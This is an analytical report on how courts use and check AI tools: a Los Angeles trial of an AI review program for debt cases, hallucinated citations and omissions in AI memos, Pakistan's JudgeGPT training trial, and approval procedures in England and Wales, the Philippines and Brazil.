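Students with the program judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for those without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They also took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

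Better detection of defects explains only part of the gain. The table shows the five requirements that some files did not meet. The original balance is the amount owed when the first lender wrote off the debt, and the chain of ownership is the record of every company that has bought the debt since.

| Requirement | Defective files (of 204) | Defects caught, without → with | Rejections that were correct, without → with |
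|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 91% → 97% | 41% → 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% → 63% | 34% → 57% |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 61% → 94% | 46% → 49% |
| Original balance | 14 | 79% → 86% | 30% → 57% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 50% → 50% | 12% → 21% |

Without the program, students often wrongly rejected files. When they rejected one over the original balance, they were right only 30% of the time. With the program, a quotation from the right page probably kept them from rejecting sound files just because they couldn't find the evidence. The program helped much less with the worst defects. Of 11 files the court should have thrown out, students caught eight without it and nine with it.

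The students who used the program caught most of its errors. For most requirements, though, they accepted a wrong finding on a few files where students without the program had avoided it.

On six of the seven requirements, the students using the program were also slightly more accurate than the program alone. On the seventh, whether the request matched the complaint, they scored 91% and the program scored 93%. The gap is only a handful of files and could be chance, but the students appear to have overturned slightly more correct findings than wrong ones on this requirement.

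The researchers also replaced the debtors' names in 155 files with names that suggested a different race or sex. The program's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. That result does not rule out bias from other details, such as addresses.

The trial differed from the court's daily work in ways that could have made the program look better or worse. The students were new to the task and had ten minutes per file, compared with four at the court, and their checklist may have improved the work of both groups. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. This was usually correct, because most requirements were satisfied, but it hid any defect the student had not reached. The analysis covers 204 reviews per group, though 66 students with 12 files each would have produced nearly twice as many. A four-hour session also cannot show whether reviewers grow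 careless after months of mostly correct findings, but Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court that could.

### How much time a proper check would take

The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Reviewing that many takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each, and would take 7,050 hours at the 14.1 minutes that the students in the audit needed. The extra 5,050 hours are roughly the work of three full-time attorneys, if each works 1,800 hours a year. Hiring them would not be impossibly expensive for the largest trial court in the country, so software is not the only way to find these defects. Worledge and colleagues agree that more staff would help, but point out that the number of cases is rising and that debt buyers may use AI to file even more.

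The trial's results also imply that students spent nearly six minutes on the seven requirements without the program and about four and a quarter minutes with it. At the faster pace, 30,000 requests would take about 2,100 hours, slightly more than the court spends now. The program might therefore be more useful for making a four-minute review accurate than for shortening it. The trial doesn't show how many errors the court's staff would still catch if the court used the program to cut the review to two minutes.

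### Why quotations help more than explanations

The Default Assistant gives a quotation and an explanation for each finding. The quotation is probably more useful, because it leads the reader to a page that the model did not write. The explanation comes from the same model as the finding, so if the model has misread the file, the explanation is likely to repeat the mistake. A reader with nothing else to go on can assess only whether it sounds plausible. The explanation may not even describe how the model reached its answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023.

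In several experiments reviewed by Worledge and colleagues, explanations of a model's reasoning led people to accept more wrong recommendations. Fok and Weld (2024) and Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people can do better if an explanation lets them check the answer against evidence. The Los Angeles trial is consistent with this but does not prove it, because no group used the program without quotations.

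Nielsen and colleagues (2024) compared AI highlighting and AI summaries in an experiment with 206 law students who worked on legal complaints. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30% without any measured loss of quality. Summaries alone made the work neither faster nor better, probably because someone with a summary has to trust it or read the document anyway, while highlighting keeps the reader in the original document.

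Highlighting can still push a reader towards the program's answer. In an earlier study, *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), participants checked statements against confidentiality agreements, and the software highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. In nearly half of the comments the researchers classified, participants said they used the highlights to find the relevant clauses. But one participant, who could not decide whether an agreement supported a statement or did not mention it, leaned towards "supports" because the AI had highlighted the passage, even though the highlighting showed only where to look.

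A judge therefore has to read the passage and ask what it proves. In the Los Angeles example, the quotation from the complaint proves only that the debt buyer alleged that the last payment was made on December 4, 2022. California law also requires the debt buyer to support that date with evidence in a sworn declaration and to sue within four years of the last payment. If the payment record attached to the declaration ended in December 2019, a claim filed in 2024 would be too late, even though the quotation was genuine.

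This check is quick because the answer is a date and the program shows where to find it. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI is most helpful where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. The biggest time savings, 30% to 34%, were mostly on requirements where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. The saving on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, was 18% and could be due to chance.

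### Looking for what the output leaves out

A memo can contain only genuine quotations and still miss the decisive point. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel describes testing a new AI tool that draws on a database of real cases. He told it to verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarise the record and write a neutral bench memo. The memo was careful and had no obvious hallucinations. Then his law clerk told him that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute for the court to decide. The tool had not raised this because nobody had asked about it.

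Schlegel says he could add a question about mootness to his instructions, but the next case might depend on a different issue. The Default Assistant has the same limit because it checks only the requirements on its list. Someone who reads the file without a list might notice an unexpected problem.

Summaries of evidence can also omit important facts. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes tests using the record of a trial over a Texas election law, which he had heard as a federal judge and which produced more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. He asked a program called Merlin to summarise how voters can vote from their cars at the kerb, and asked an intern to do the same from one witness's testimony on one day. The intern wrote that the process may take more than 45 minutes. Merlin's summary was longer and linked to several witnesses, but it did not include how long the process takes.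 Rodriguez found it a useful starting point and only slightly more general than the intern's. But the time could matter in a dispute about access to voting, and a reader who checked every link would not have learned of it.

The wording of the request can cause omissions too. Rodriguez also had Merlin draft findings on the part of the law that restricted paid canvassing in the presence of postal ballots. Only two or three of the first draft's 12 pages were relevant, and it discussed parties whom the court had already dismissed from the case. He then wrote a much more detailed prompt and got specific, accurate examples of events that organisations had cancelled and volunteers they could not recruit. But the new prompt asked for examples of witnesses' confusion and findings showing how the law had limited the organisations' work, and not for evidence that the law was clear or had changed little.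 Rodriguez had already published his own findings and did not use the draft. A judge who used such a draft could have ten pages of genuine citations that mostly support one side.

A judge can reduce this risk by asking for the evidence on both sides. Schlegel's prompts include a request for the facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores. Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*, suggests asking a program what perspectives its previous answer lacked. The reply may point to something worth looking up, but it comes from the same model and cannot show that nothing else is missing.

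*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a screen that compares two AI summaries of the same testimony with a list of facts from the transcript. It shows which facts appear in both summaries, only one, or neither, so a reader can see some omissions without rereading the whole transcript. The screen cannot reveal an omitted fact that is also missing from the list, so the reader depends on whoever or whatever compiled the list.

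There is no good measurement of how often judges notice omissions. The closest figure from Los Angeles is for defects in the chain of ownership, which often involve missing evidence for one of the sales. Students caught half of these defects, with or without the program, but there were only six defective files, so the true rate could be quite different.

### Checking authorities

Invented authorities are the best-known AI error in court. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (July 2026) reported that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified more than 1,700 cases involving AI hallucinations. The hallucinations come mainly from the parties' filings, though some judges have also issued rulings with false citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) draws on more than 1,000 filings containing hallucinations. It finds that the number of such filings is growing and that hallucination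 rates have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next.

Legal research products that retrieve real cases still make mistakes. In 2024 tests of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, Magesh and colleagues found errors in 17% to 33% of responses. They counted incorrect statements of law and real sources that did not support the claim, as well as invented cases. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes all of these errors as fabricated citations, which probably overstates the number of invented cases. The products have changed since the tests.

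It is easier to detect a case that does not exist than a real case that someone has misused:

| Error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation in a legal database |
| The court, year or page is wrong | Compare the citation with the database entry |
| The quotation is invented or altered | Search for it in the full text of the judgment |
| The passage comes from a dissent | Check which judge wrote it and whether the majority agreed |
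| The case does not support the point | Read the cited page and the facts of the case |
| A later court has overruled the case | Check its later history |
| A controlling case is missing | Search again, starting from the legal question |

Lebovits, a New York judge, calls this a "cite and substance" review, after the way law journal editors check articles. He lists warning signs such as impossible page numbers, or a draft that cites a real case without discussing its facts. Unusually even sentences and overused dashes are weaker evidence, because people write that way too. AI tools are also known to confuse a dissent with the majority opinion, as Butler (2026) notes in *The prepared judge*, an article for Thomson Reuters, which sells such tools.

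Some judges use AI for part of this work. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, has her chambers use AI to check orders for invented cases before they go out, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Rodriguez's chambers use Clearbrief, a program that scores how well each sentence of a draft matches the source it cites. Schlegel has an AI tool review the draft, then uses citation-checking software, and finally has a person confirm the citations and the facts.

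An AI check can find errors but cannot yet show that there are none. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that leading LLMs accept citations to the right case but the wrong page, apparently because the page deals with the same topic. If a program flags a good citation, the judge loses a minute opening it, but a bad citation that it passes ends up in the ruling if nobody else checks.

Checking every citation would not settle an open legal question. In the Texas case, the parties disagreed about how strictly the court should review the canvassing restriction. Merlin's draft applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which Rodriguez had also chosen. He suspects that the program used it because the plaintiffs, who favoured it, had filed more briefs. If so, the draft reached the right answer for a reason unrelated to the law, which a judge could discover only by working through the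 competing authorities.

Several of the 13 judges in the interviews avoid AI for legal research because checking the results used up any time it saved. But in a December 2025 survey of 112 federal judges, which Lebovits cites, legal research was the most common use of AI, at 30%. The survey doesn't show how thoroughly those judges check the results.

### Writing the reasons

Judges who use AI disagree about whether it should help write the reasons. Dominguez Braswell does not let it draft opinions, and Rodriguez does not use it to draft orders. Schlegel lets a program write a first draft once the court has settled on a result. The prompt states the result and has a blank for the reasons. Some of the 13 judges interviewed have also tried AI drafts, but only after deciding the case themselves.

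Schlegel's prompt makes the judge supply the reasons before seeing any AI draft that could persuade them. If the judge fills in the blank with a full chain of reasoning, the program mainly improves the wording. But if the judge enters only "the claim is out of time", the program has to supply the steps, and the judge is then editing the program's argument.

No experiment has tested whether judges who edit an AI draft miss flaws they would have found by writing the reasons themselves. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students legal drafting tasks and found that GPT-4 saved a lot of time with little or no change in quality. But judges also write drafts to find out whether a decision can be justified. Researchers could test whether editing serves this purpose as well by giving judges files in which the obvious result is wrong, then comparing how many change their minds while writing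 their own reasons with how many do so while editing an AI draft.

A British tax judge has published a short account of a simpler use of AI. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal had to decide which documents the tax authority must disclose in a dispute over about £15 million. He used AI mainly to summarise the case papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did no legal research with AI. He thought the case was well suited to this approach because he could decide the procedural question on the papers, without hearing witnesses or judging anyone's honesty. The main papers were five written submissions and their enclosures, so he could realistically compare the summaries with the originals.

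McNall's reasons address the parties' arguments on each category of documents and explain why he ordered some disclosure and refused the rest. A losing party can test that reasoning against its own submissions. McNall does not describe how he checked the summaries, so the parties have to trust that the summaries are accurate unless they find a mistake in the decision.

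## What judges are taught and what training changes

A judge needs no technical skill to look up a case that an AI memo cites, but does need to know that the memo may be wrong, and in what ways. Many judges use AI tools before being taught this. Researchers have tested one course on more than a thousand judges in Pakistan, in a trial of a chatbot called JudgeGPT. They measured how often judges used the chatbot, what they used it for and how many cases their courts closed, but not whether the course helped judges find errors.

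### How many judges have had training

The December 2025 survey of American federal judges, which found that legal research was the most common use of AI, also covered training. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 502 judges from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22.4% used one every week or every day. Of the 108 who answered the training question, 29% had attended a course provided by their court administration, 10% knew of a course but had not attended, 45% said there had been none, and 16% were not sure.

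About three-quarters of the judges who knew of a course attended it, so lack of interest does not seem to be the main obstacle. Attendance was lowest among district judges, at 17%, compared with 40% of magistrate judges and 37% of bankruptcy judges. Almost a quarter of district judges did not know whether their court had offered a course.

These figures are rough. Even if the judges who replied were typical, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, and judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals judges replied. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers about use, saying that they did not use AI in their work just after reporting that they used at least one tool on a list of product names. And because Jaitley and colleagues asked only about training from court administrations, a judge who had learned about AI only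 at a conference would count as untrained.

The survey had no question about training for law clerks, who often do the research. The judges reported that their staff used AI slightly more than they did themselves. One described a clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases in the AI memo, 10 were fake. The clerk had already researched the question, which presumably made the fakes easier to spot than they would be for a clerk who started with the AI memo.

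In a 2024 survey by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, 44% of respondents had used AI for their work, but only 9% had received training or information about it from their organisation. The respondents came from many countries and included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, but they were not a random sample, so the percentages do not describe judges worldwide. Both surveys still suggest a gap between AI use and training, though neither shows what existing courses teach.

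### What a judge needs to be able to do

The EU's AI Act asks courts to support their staff's knowledge of AI but sets no syllabus and no minimum number of hours. The kinds of output that judges receive, and the errors in them, suggest at least six skills:

- reading a probability and an error rate;
- recognising tasks that an LLM does badly;
- tracing a citation to its source;
- noticing an omission, which requires some idea of what the file ought to contain;
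- protecting confidential data, which requires knowing where a pasted document will go and who can read it;
- explaining a departure from a recommendation.

Judges do not all need these skills equally. A bail judge who is given a printed risk score has no citations to trace, and a judge who uses a chatbot only to edit letters can manage without statistics. A single course for a whole judiciary will therefore probably teach some judges skills they never use.

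### The course for Pakistan's trial judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) developed a course with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, the country's main training institution for judges, and describe it in *Courts of Tomorrow*. The course had six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, which judges attended on Zoom at 7:30 in the evening, after court. They also had five home assignments that required them to use AI, quizzes in class and a final project. Those who completed the course received a certificate from the academy and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and the top 1% could attend a symposium in Zurich.

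The lectures explained what JudgeGPT could and could not do and showed examples of helpful and problematic answers. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and the teachers repeatedly told them to check the program's answers against the sources. The course thus covered some of the six skills much better than others:

| Skill | Coverage in the JudgeGPT course |
|---|---|
| Reading a probability and an error rate | No mention in the paper |
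| Recognising tasks that an LLM does badly | Yes, with examples |
| Tracing a citation | Yes, with practice |
| Noticing an omission | Practice in summarising, but no specific exercise in the paper |
| Protecting confidential data | A lecture on legal ethics and technology; no details in the paper |
| Explaining a departure from a recommendation | No mention in the paper |

Some of these gaps make sense, because JudgeGPT does not calculate risk scores. The weak coverage of omissions matters more, because the course presented summarising as a valuable, low-risk use of an LLM. Checking each statement in a summary against its source does not reveal what the summary leaves out.

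The course also classed editing existing text as low-risk. It probably is if the only danger is a false statement of law, but a judge who wants help with the grammar of a draft judgment has to paste the draft into the program. The paper's example prompts include whole judgments, from which the researchers had to remove the parties' names before publication. A Quebec judge who took the Pakistani course would learn to prefer a use that guidelines in Quebec reject on confidentiality grounds.

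### The JudgeGPT trial

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches a collection of 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes by keyword and retrieves the ten passages that match best. The model then writes an answer with footnotes, which the judge can open to read the passages. It has hidden instructions to cite only cases from the collection. The keyword search can miss a relevant case that uses different words.

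The 1,559 judges who enrolled came from 118 districts and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Mehmood and colleagues divided them into three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-specific | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Generic without access | 182 | No | Technology and law |

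The generic course also had six lectures. It covered legal research websites, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT. Comparing the two groups with access to JudgeGPT should therefore show what the tool-specific course adds, and comparing the two groups that took the generic course should show the effect of access alone.

Forty weeks after getting access, judges from the tool-specific course had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, while those from the generic course had sent fewer than 50. The claim that tool-specific training raised use fourfold is based on this comparison. Some of the extra prompts were homework, but the gap kept growing after the lectures ended. Judges' familiarity with office software and search engines hardly changed, so the course did not simply make them more comfortable with computers.

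Most judges in the tool-specific group had no chance of being assigned to either of the other two groups in these comparisons. According to the experiment's design plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges registered in February 2024, and all of them were to take the tool-specific course. The researchers randomly chose 487 to start immediately and 492 to start in September. Another 580 judges registered later, and in October 2024 the researchers randomly divided only these judges among the three groups, with 218 assigned to the tool-specific course and 362 to the generic course, with or without access.

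This matters because the later registrants differed somewhat from the others. They rated their workload slightly lower, at an average of about 6.1 compared with 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and were less confident about their legal research. They also received the program almost a year after the first cohort, when judges had more alternatives to it.

The fairest comparison is between the 218 judges and the 362 judges from the same lottery. Mehmood and colleagues report this comparison for the survey answers. Judges from the tool-specific course were about 8 percentage points more likely to use generative AI frequently than judges without access, with a margin of error of plus or minus 13 points or so. For the first cohort of 487, the difference was 21 points. The paper does not count prompts separately for the 218. A fourfold gap is probably too large to come only from differences between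 early and late registrants, but its true size is uncertain.

The plan also included a warning about hallucinations in the generic group's version of JudgeGPT, but does not mention one for the other judges. If only the generic group saw the warning, it may have discouraged some of them from using the program, and the course would then account for less of the gap.

### What judges used the program for

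For the average judge, about 40% of conversations included a general legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family case. About 17% included a request to improve existing text, 15% a request to write something new, 12% a search for authorities and 8% a question about how to decide a specific case. Only 4% included a request to summarise a document or answer questions about it.

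Judges from the tool-specific course devoted a larger share of their conversations to editing and summarising, and a smaller share to general legal questions, than judges from the generic course. The first group seems to have heeded the teachers' warning that an LLM is especially likely to invent answers to such questions.

The tool-specific course almost certainly led judges to ask more risky general legal questions overall, even though these made up a smaller share of their conversations. Judges who took the course sent at least four times as many prompts, so their total number of such questions would have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than three-quarters. It cannot have dropped that far, because these questions still made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations, and most of the judges in that average had taken the course. They probably received more wrong answers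 as a result, but whether this did any harm depends on how many of those answers they checked.

About a fifth of the prompts asked JudgeGPT to make a substantive choice. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their father's business and asked what the "fate of case" should be. The tool-specific course seems to have increased the share of requests from judges who had already decided and wanted help with the text. Mehmood and colleagues do not report that it reduced the share from judges who left the decision to the program. Under Gujarat's policy, a judge who asked the program to choose the outcome would face discipline.

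Use also declined over time. The number of judges and other users who logged in each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and fell to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 with accounts. Some judges may have gone back to their old habits, and others may have switched to commercial chatbots. Among judges without access to JudgeGPT, 55% said they often used generative AI. A judge who has switched programs would still benefit from the habit of opening sources, but not from lessons on which buttons to press in the old program.

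### Whether the courts closed more cases

The most widely quoted result is that courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Mehmood and colleagues had no records of how many cases each judge closed, only annual totals for each district up to 2024. They therefore calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to the first cohort, which took the course in March and April 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share closed more cases that year than they had before:

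cases resolved = β × (share trained) × (1 in 2024, 0 in earlier years) + district effect + year effect + other factors

The district effect allows for permanent differences between places, and the year effect for changes across the whole country. The estimated β is 9,239. In the median district, about 20% of judges were in the first cohort, which implies about 1,848 additional cases a year (0.20 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the average of 29,200.

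This figure does not show what training adds, because the first cohort received the program and the course together. The judges who got the program with the generic course started only in 2025, after the court records end. If the increase is real, the program alone might have caused it.

The program and the course also may not have caused all of the increase. The lottery determined which volunteers started first but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district with an energetic chief judge might have had many volunteers and also worked harder on its backlog. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers. Judges in the second cohort received the program in September 2024, so districts with few judges in the first cohort may still have had it for part of the year.

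Pakistan's district courts closed about 3.3 million cases in 2023 and nearly 5 million in 2024. That 50% increase is too large to be due to a chatbot for a few hundred judges. Controlling for the year removes the average national change from the comparison, but not the effect of a campaign or a change in record-keeping that affected some districts more than others.

The estimate also implies very large gains for each judge. In their cost calculation, Mehmood and colleagues assume that a judge with JudgeGPT closes 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. In 2024, the average active user had between 10 and 24 conversations with it a month. Each conversation would have had to lead to about 1.5 to 4 more rulings, although many were only general questions about the law.

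An error in the data could be part of the explanation. In the paper's summary statistics, the share of trained judges has a maximum of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. If the calculation used such values, a few extreme districts could account for much of the result. But the increase remained when the researchers left out one region at a time, and districts with many trained judges had not followed a clearly different trend before 2024. It is reasonable to conclude that output may have risen, but not to rely on the 6.3% figure.

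### Whether the rulings were right

In a 2025 report to the United Nations, Satterthwaite hoped that trials like this one could objectively show how AI affects the quality of rulings. Mehmood and colleagues looked for such an effect in appeals and the text of judgments.

Appeals fell slightly in districts with more trained judges. In a district with the median share of trained judges, the estimated drop is about 0.17 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19. That is less than 1% and could easily be chance. The count includes only appeals that other judges heard within the trial courts, because appeals to the High Courts take years.

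Even a complete count of appeals would be a poor measure of correctness. A tenant who loses because the judge relied on an invented case may have no money for an appeal, or may not know that the case is invented. Other people appeal correct rulings to gain time. The appeal rate also falls if a court uses a new tool to close many simple cases that nobody would have appealed. A sharp rise in appeals would have been a warning, but the lack of one doesn't show that the rulings were right.

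To assess the text of judgments, the researchers had an LLM compare rulings each judge wrote before and after the course. The LLM preferred the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for judges from the tool-specific course and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. To check this method, two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs without knowing which ruling came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the LLM about 71% of the time, almost as often as with each other (73%).

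The improvement is statistically weak. The lawyers who compared the two judgments did not have the case files, so they could assess whether the reasoning was clear, but not whether the judge had misreported a witness or overlooked a document. The judges had also submitted the judgments themselves as part of the course and may have chosen their better ones.

The researchers also counted the references to statutes and precedents in each ruling as a measure of legal argument, and found no clear change. They do not report checking whether the references were genuine, so the count could include invented precedents.

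The researchers classified the conversations with JudgeGPT using only the judges' prompts, not the program's answers. The paper therefore does not show how often the program gave a false citation or how often a judge caught one. It also does not report how often judges opened the footnotes, which would have shown whether they tried to check. The course taught verification in several lectures, but the trial offers no evidence that judges verified more afterwards.

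The trial also provides little support for the opposite claim, that AI without training makes rulings worse, although the paper's ethics appendix warns that it may. Judges who had JudgeGPT and only the generic course got better quality ratings than judges without JudgeGPT, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a decline. Their rulings seemed to contain more AI-written text than those of judges who took the tool-specific course, but this difference could also be due to chance.

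All the judges were volunteers who gave up their evenings, and more than 95% handed in at least one assignment. A compulsory course would include judges who dislike AI or have no time for homework, and might change their behaviour less. But it would also reach judges who use AI without realising they need instruction, and they may have the most to learn.

### How a course could test error detection

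The planted-error experiment that could test the AI Act's oversight safeguards could also test a judicial academy's course. Each judge would check an AI memo containing a few planted errors against a case file. Half of the judges, chosen at random, would do this before the course and the other half after it. If those tested after the course found more of the errors, the course would have taught them to check better.

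The examiners would again need to count the correct passages that judges rejected, in case the course had only made them distrust everything. Repeating the exercise six months later would show whether the lesson lasted. The Los Angeles study of debt cases cannot show what effect its training had, because all the students received the training, whether or not they used the program.

The exercise should have a realistic time limit. The judges in the Pakistani trial decided about 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or roughly 35 minutes per case. Reading three precedents properly could take most of that time. Court rules are usually written on the assumption that a judge will check everything, and a course can teach judges how to do this but cannot give them more time. Judges with such caseloads also need to learn which parts of an output to check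 first, and when checking would take so long that they should not use the program.

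## How courts approve, test and monitor AI tools

Someone other than the judge has to test an AI tool before judges rely on it, because checking one output does not show how often the tool is wrong. The testing has to continue afterwards, because an update can change how the tool behaves. England and Wales, the Philippines and Brazil have all set up procedures for this, but they differ on who may approve a tool for use in the courts.

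### Who approves a tool

In the Philippines, the full Supreme Court decides. It adopted a binding governance framework for AI in the judiciary on February 18, 2026 and made it public on March 19, according to Manila Bulletin's *SC adopts framework on AI use in judiciary* (2026). The fullest description comes from a Philippine specialist in AI governance, Batapa-Sigue (2026), in *Leading innovation from the bench*. In outline, a tool goes through five stages:

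1. The vendor discloses how the tool works, including its data models, limitations and safeguards, and must justify any claim that a trade secret prevents disclosure.
2. A permanent committee assesses the risks and advises the court. Advocates Philippines' *SC Approves Human-Centered AI Rules; Affirms Human Judgment In Courts* lists its members as coming from the judiciary, the legal community, technical fields and ethics.
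3. The full court decides, case by case, whether courts may use the tool and how far.
4. Courts try the tool in a pilot before a wider rollout.
5. Users disclose each use and keep the output, while the committee oversees the tool and develops a way to report incidents.

In England and Wales, a central steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI decides whether to approve AI tools. It considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or a new use can proceed, Scottish Legal News reports. Reviewing new uses matters because a program that transcribes hearings well may summarise them badly. The requirement appears to mean that a court would have to go back to the group before using an approved transcription tool to write summaries.

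The judiciary's position statement of October 9, 2026, quoted by Legal Cheek, makes this group the "sole route for oversight" of AI tools. But the Ministry of Justice is also developing AI for the criminal courts, and Computer Weekly reports that it has its own AI steering group of senior ministry leaders. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary applies its statement to tools "used by or on behalf of the judiciary". That should include the ministry's planned tool to help judges schedule trials, but may not include the AI assistants the ministry wants to give lawyers and court staff, even though their work affects what a judge reads.

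Brazil leaves more to individual courts. Resolution 615/2025 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (2025), the council that supervises the country's courts, sets rules for developing, auditing and monitoring AI. Tamer (2025) notes in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro* that it covers the whole judiciary except the Supreme Federal Court. A court may develop or buy a tool but must first assign it a risk class. A national committee can revise the classes and decide whether commercial products are suitable for judges. According to Itabira Online, a local news site, the committee started with 15 members, including representatives of the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (2026) changed the membership rules in March 2026.

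| | England and Wales | Philippines | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Judge-led steering group | Full Supreme Court | Each court, under national rules |
| Before use | Legal, ethical, operational, security and data review | Risk assessment, explained to users in plain language | Risk classification |
| Telling the parties | No general duty | Required | Judge's choice when AI helps draft a ruling |
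| Record of use | No general duty in the 2025 guidance | User must keep the output | Automatic entry in the court's system when AI helps draft a ruling |

The Philippine procedure is the strictest and, so far, the slowest. On October 12, 2026, nearly eight months after adopting the framework, the court still allowed only one AI tool, a transcription program called Scriptix, according to Daily Tribune's *Leonen urges legal professionals to use AI critically to prevent injustice* (2026). Philippine judges therefore have no lawful way to get an AI summary of a long contract, and some may be tempted to use a private chatbot, which would leave no record.

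In Brazil, judges may use chatbots if they follow the risk rules, and many courts run their own AI projects, so the national committee has to find out what exists before it can monitor anything. The committee met on November 7, 2025, eight months after the resolution. The minutes, published as the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), mention a letter sent two days before the meeting to state, federal and labour courts about mapping their AI projects.

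### What a risk assessment can decide

Brazil and the Philippines both classify AI tools by how courts use them. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) puts most tools that profile people's behaviour in the high-risk class, along with tools that help weigh evidence in contested cases. High-risk tools need regular audits and continuous monitoring. The resolution also bans some uses, including predicting reoffending from people's traits or behaviour to support a ruling. The Philippines bans AI that manipulates behaviour or tracks people in real time by their faces or other biometric data. It classes predictive AI as high-risk but allows it.

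A bail score like the Public Safety Assessment would need the full court's approval in the Philippines and would probably be unlawful in Brazil. Brazil would probably classify a program like the Default Assistant as high-risk because it assesses evidence.

The risk classes are less helpful for tools that seem harmless. The Philippine framework puts transcription in its limited-risk class, but a transcript is often the only version of the testimony that an appeal court sees. Justice Marvic Leonen, who chairs the court's AI committee, told law students in October about a woman who stopped twice while testifying because she could not find the words. The interpreter left out the pauses, so the software-generated transcript did not show them either. A judge who reads that transcript may think the witness was more fluent and confident than she was.

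A risk class also does not show whether a tool works. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, examined the state's rules on legal AI. The court system's technology division approves tools for judges and staff, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A judge might reasonably but wrongly take approval of a chatbot to mean that somebody has tested it on witness statements. The policy does warn that general-purpose tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations.

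Williams argues that when legal institutions do not know how often a tool fails, they prescribe training, checklists and human review instead of gathering evidence, and leave judges to improvise their own tests. The criticism applies beyond New York. A committee can complete risk, privacy and security reviews without anyone checking any of the tool's summaries against their sources.

### What the pilots have measured

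A useful pilot would measure how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Williams takes these three measures from risk analysis. A tool that makes ten obvious spelling mistakes per page may be safer than one that drops the word "not" once in a hundred pages.

The clearest published result from the three countries is about speed. Philippine courts that tested the transcription tool Scriptix in 2023 and 2024 reported that transcription took 50% less time on average, and some reported savings of up to 80%, according to de Villa's *SC: AI must only help, ‘not replace,’ human judgment*. In June 2025, the Office of the Court Administrator told stenographers to use Scriptix. The figures are the courts' own and do not measure the accuracy of the transcripts. Stenographers still have to review and edit the text before a judge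 accepts it as the official transcript, and the time saved is only worthwhile if they catch the errors. Scriptix was already in use when the Supreme Court adopted its framework, so no tool has yet gone through the new procedure from first proposal to general use.

The English pilots addressed better questions, testing how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. They covered summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. The judiciary has used the lessons to write its position statement. Rose and Scottish Legal News report no error rates, checking times or sample sizes. Without such figures, a judge who receives an AI chronology knows that colleagues found the checking manageable, but can't tell whether to expect one wrong date in ten or one in a thousand.

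One AI tool used in England helps judges anonymise judgments. The judge writes the judgment as usual, the program suggests what to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion, according to a speech by Sir Colin Birss reported in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). Testers could measure the tool's accuracy fairly easily by counting the names it misses in the original versions of judgments that people have already anonymised. Its mistakes would differ in seriousness, since removing a harmless street name makes the judgment slightly harder to read, while missing the name of a child's school could identify the child.

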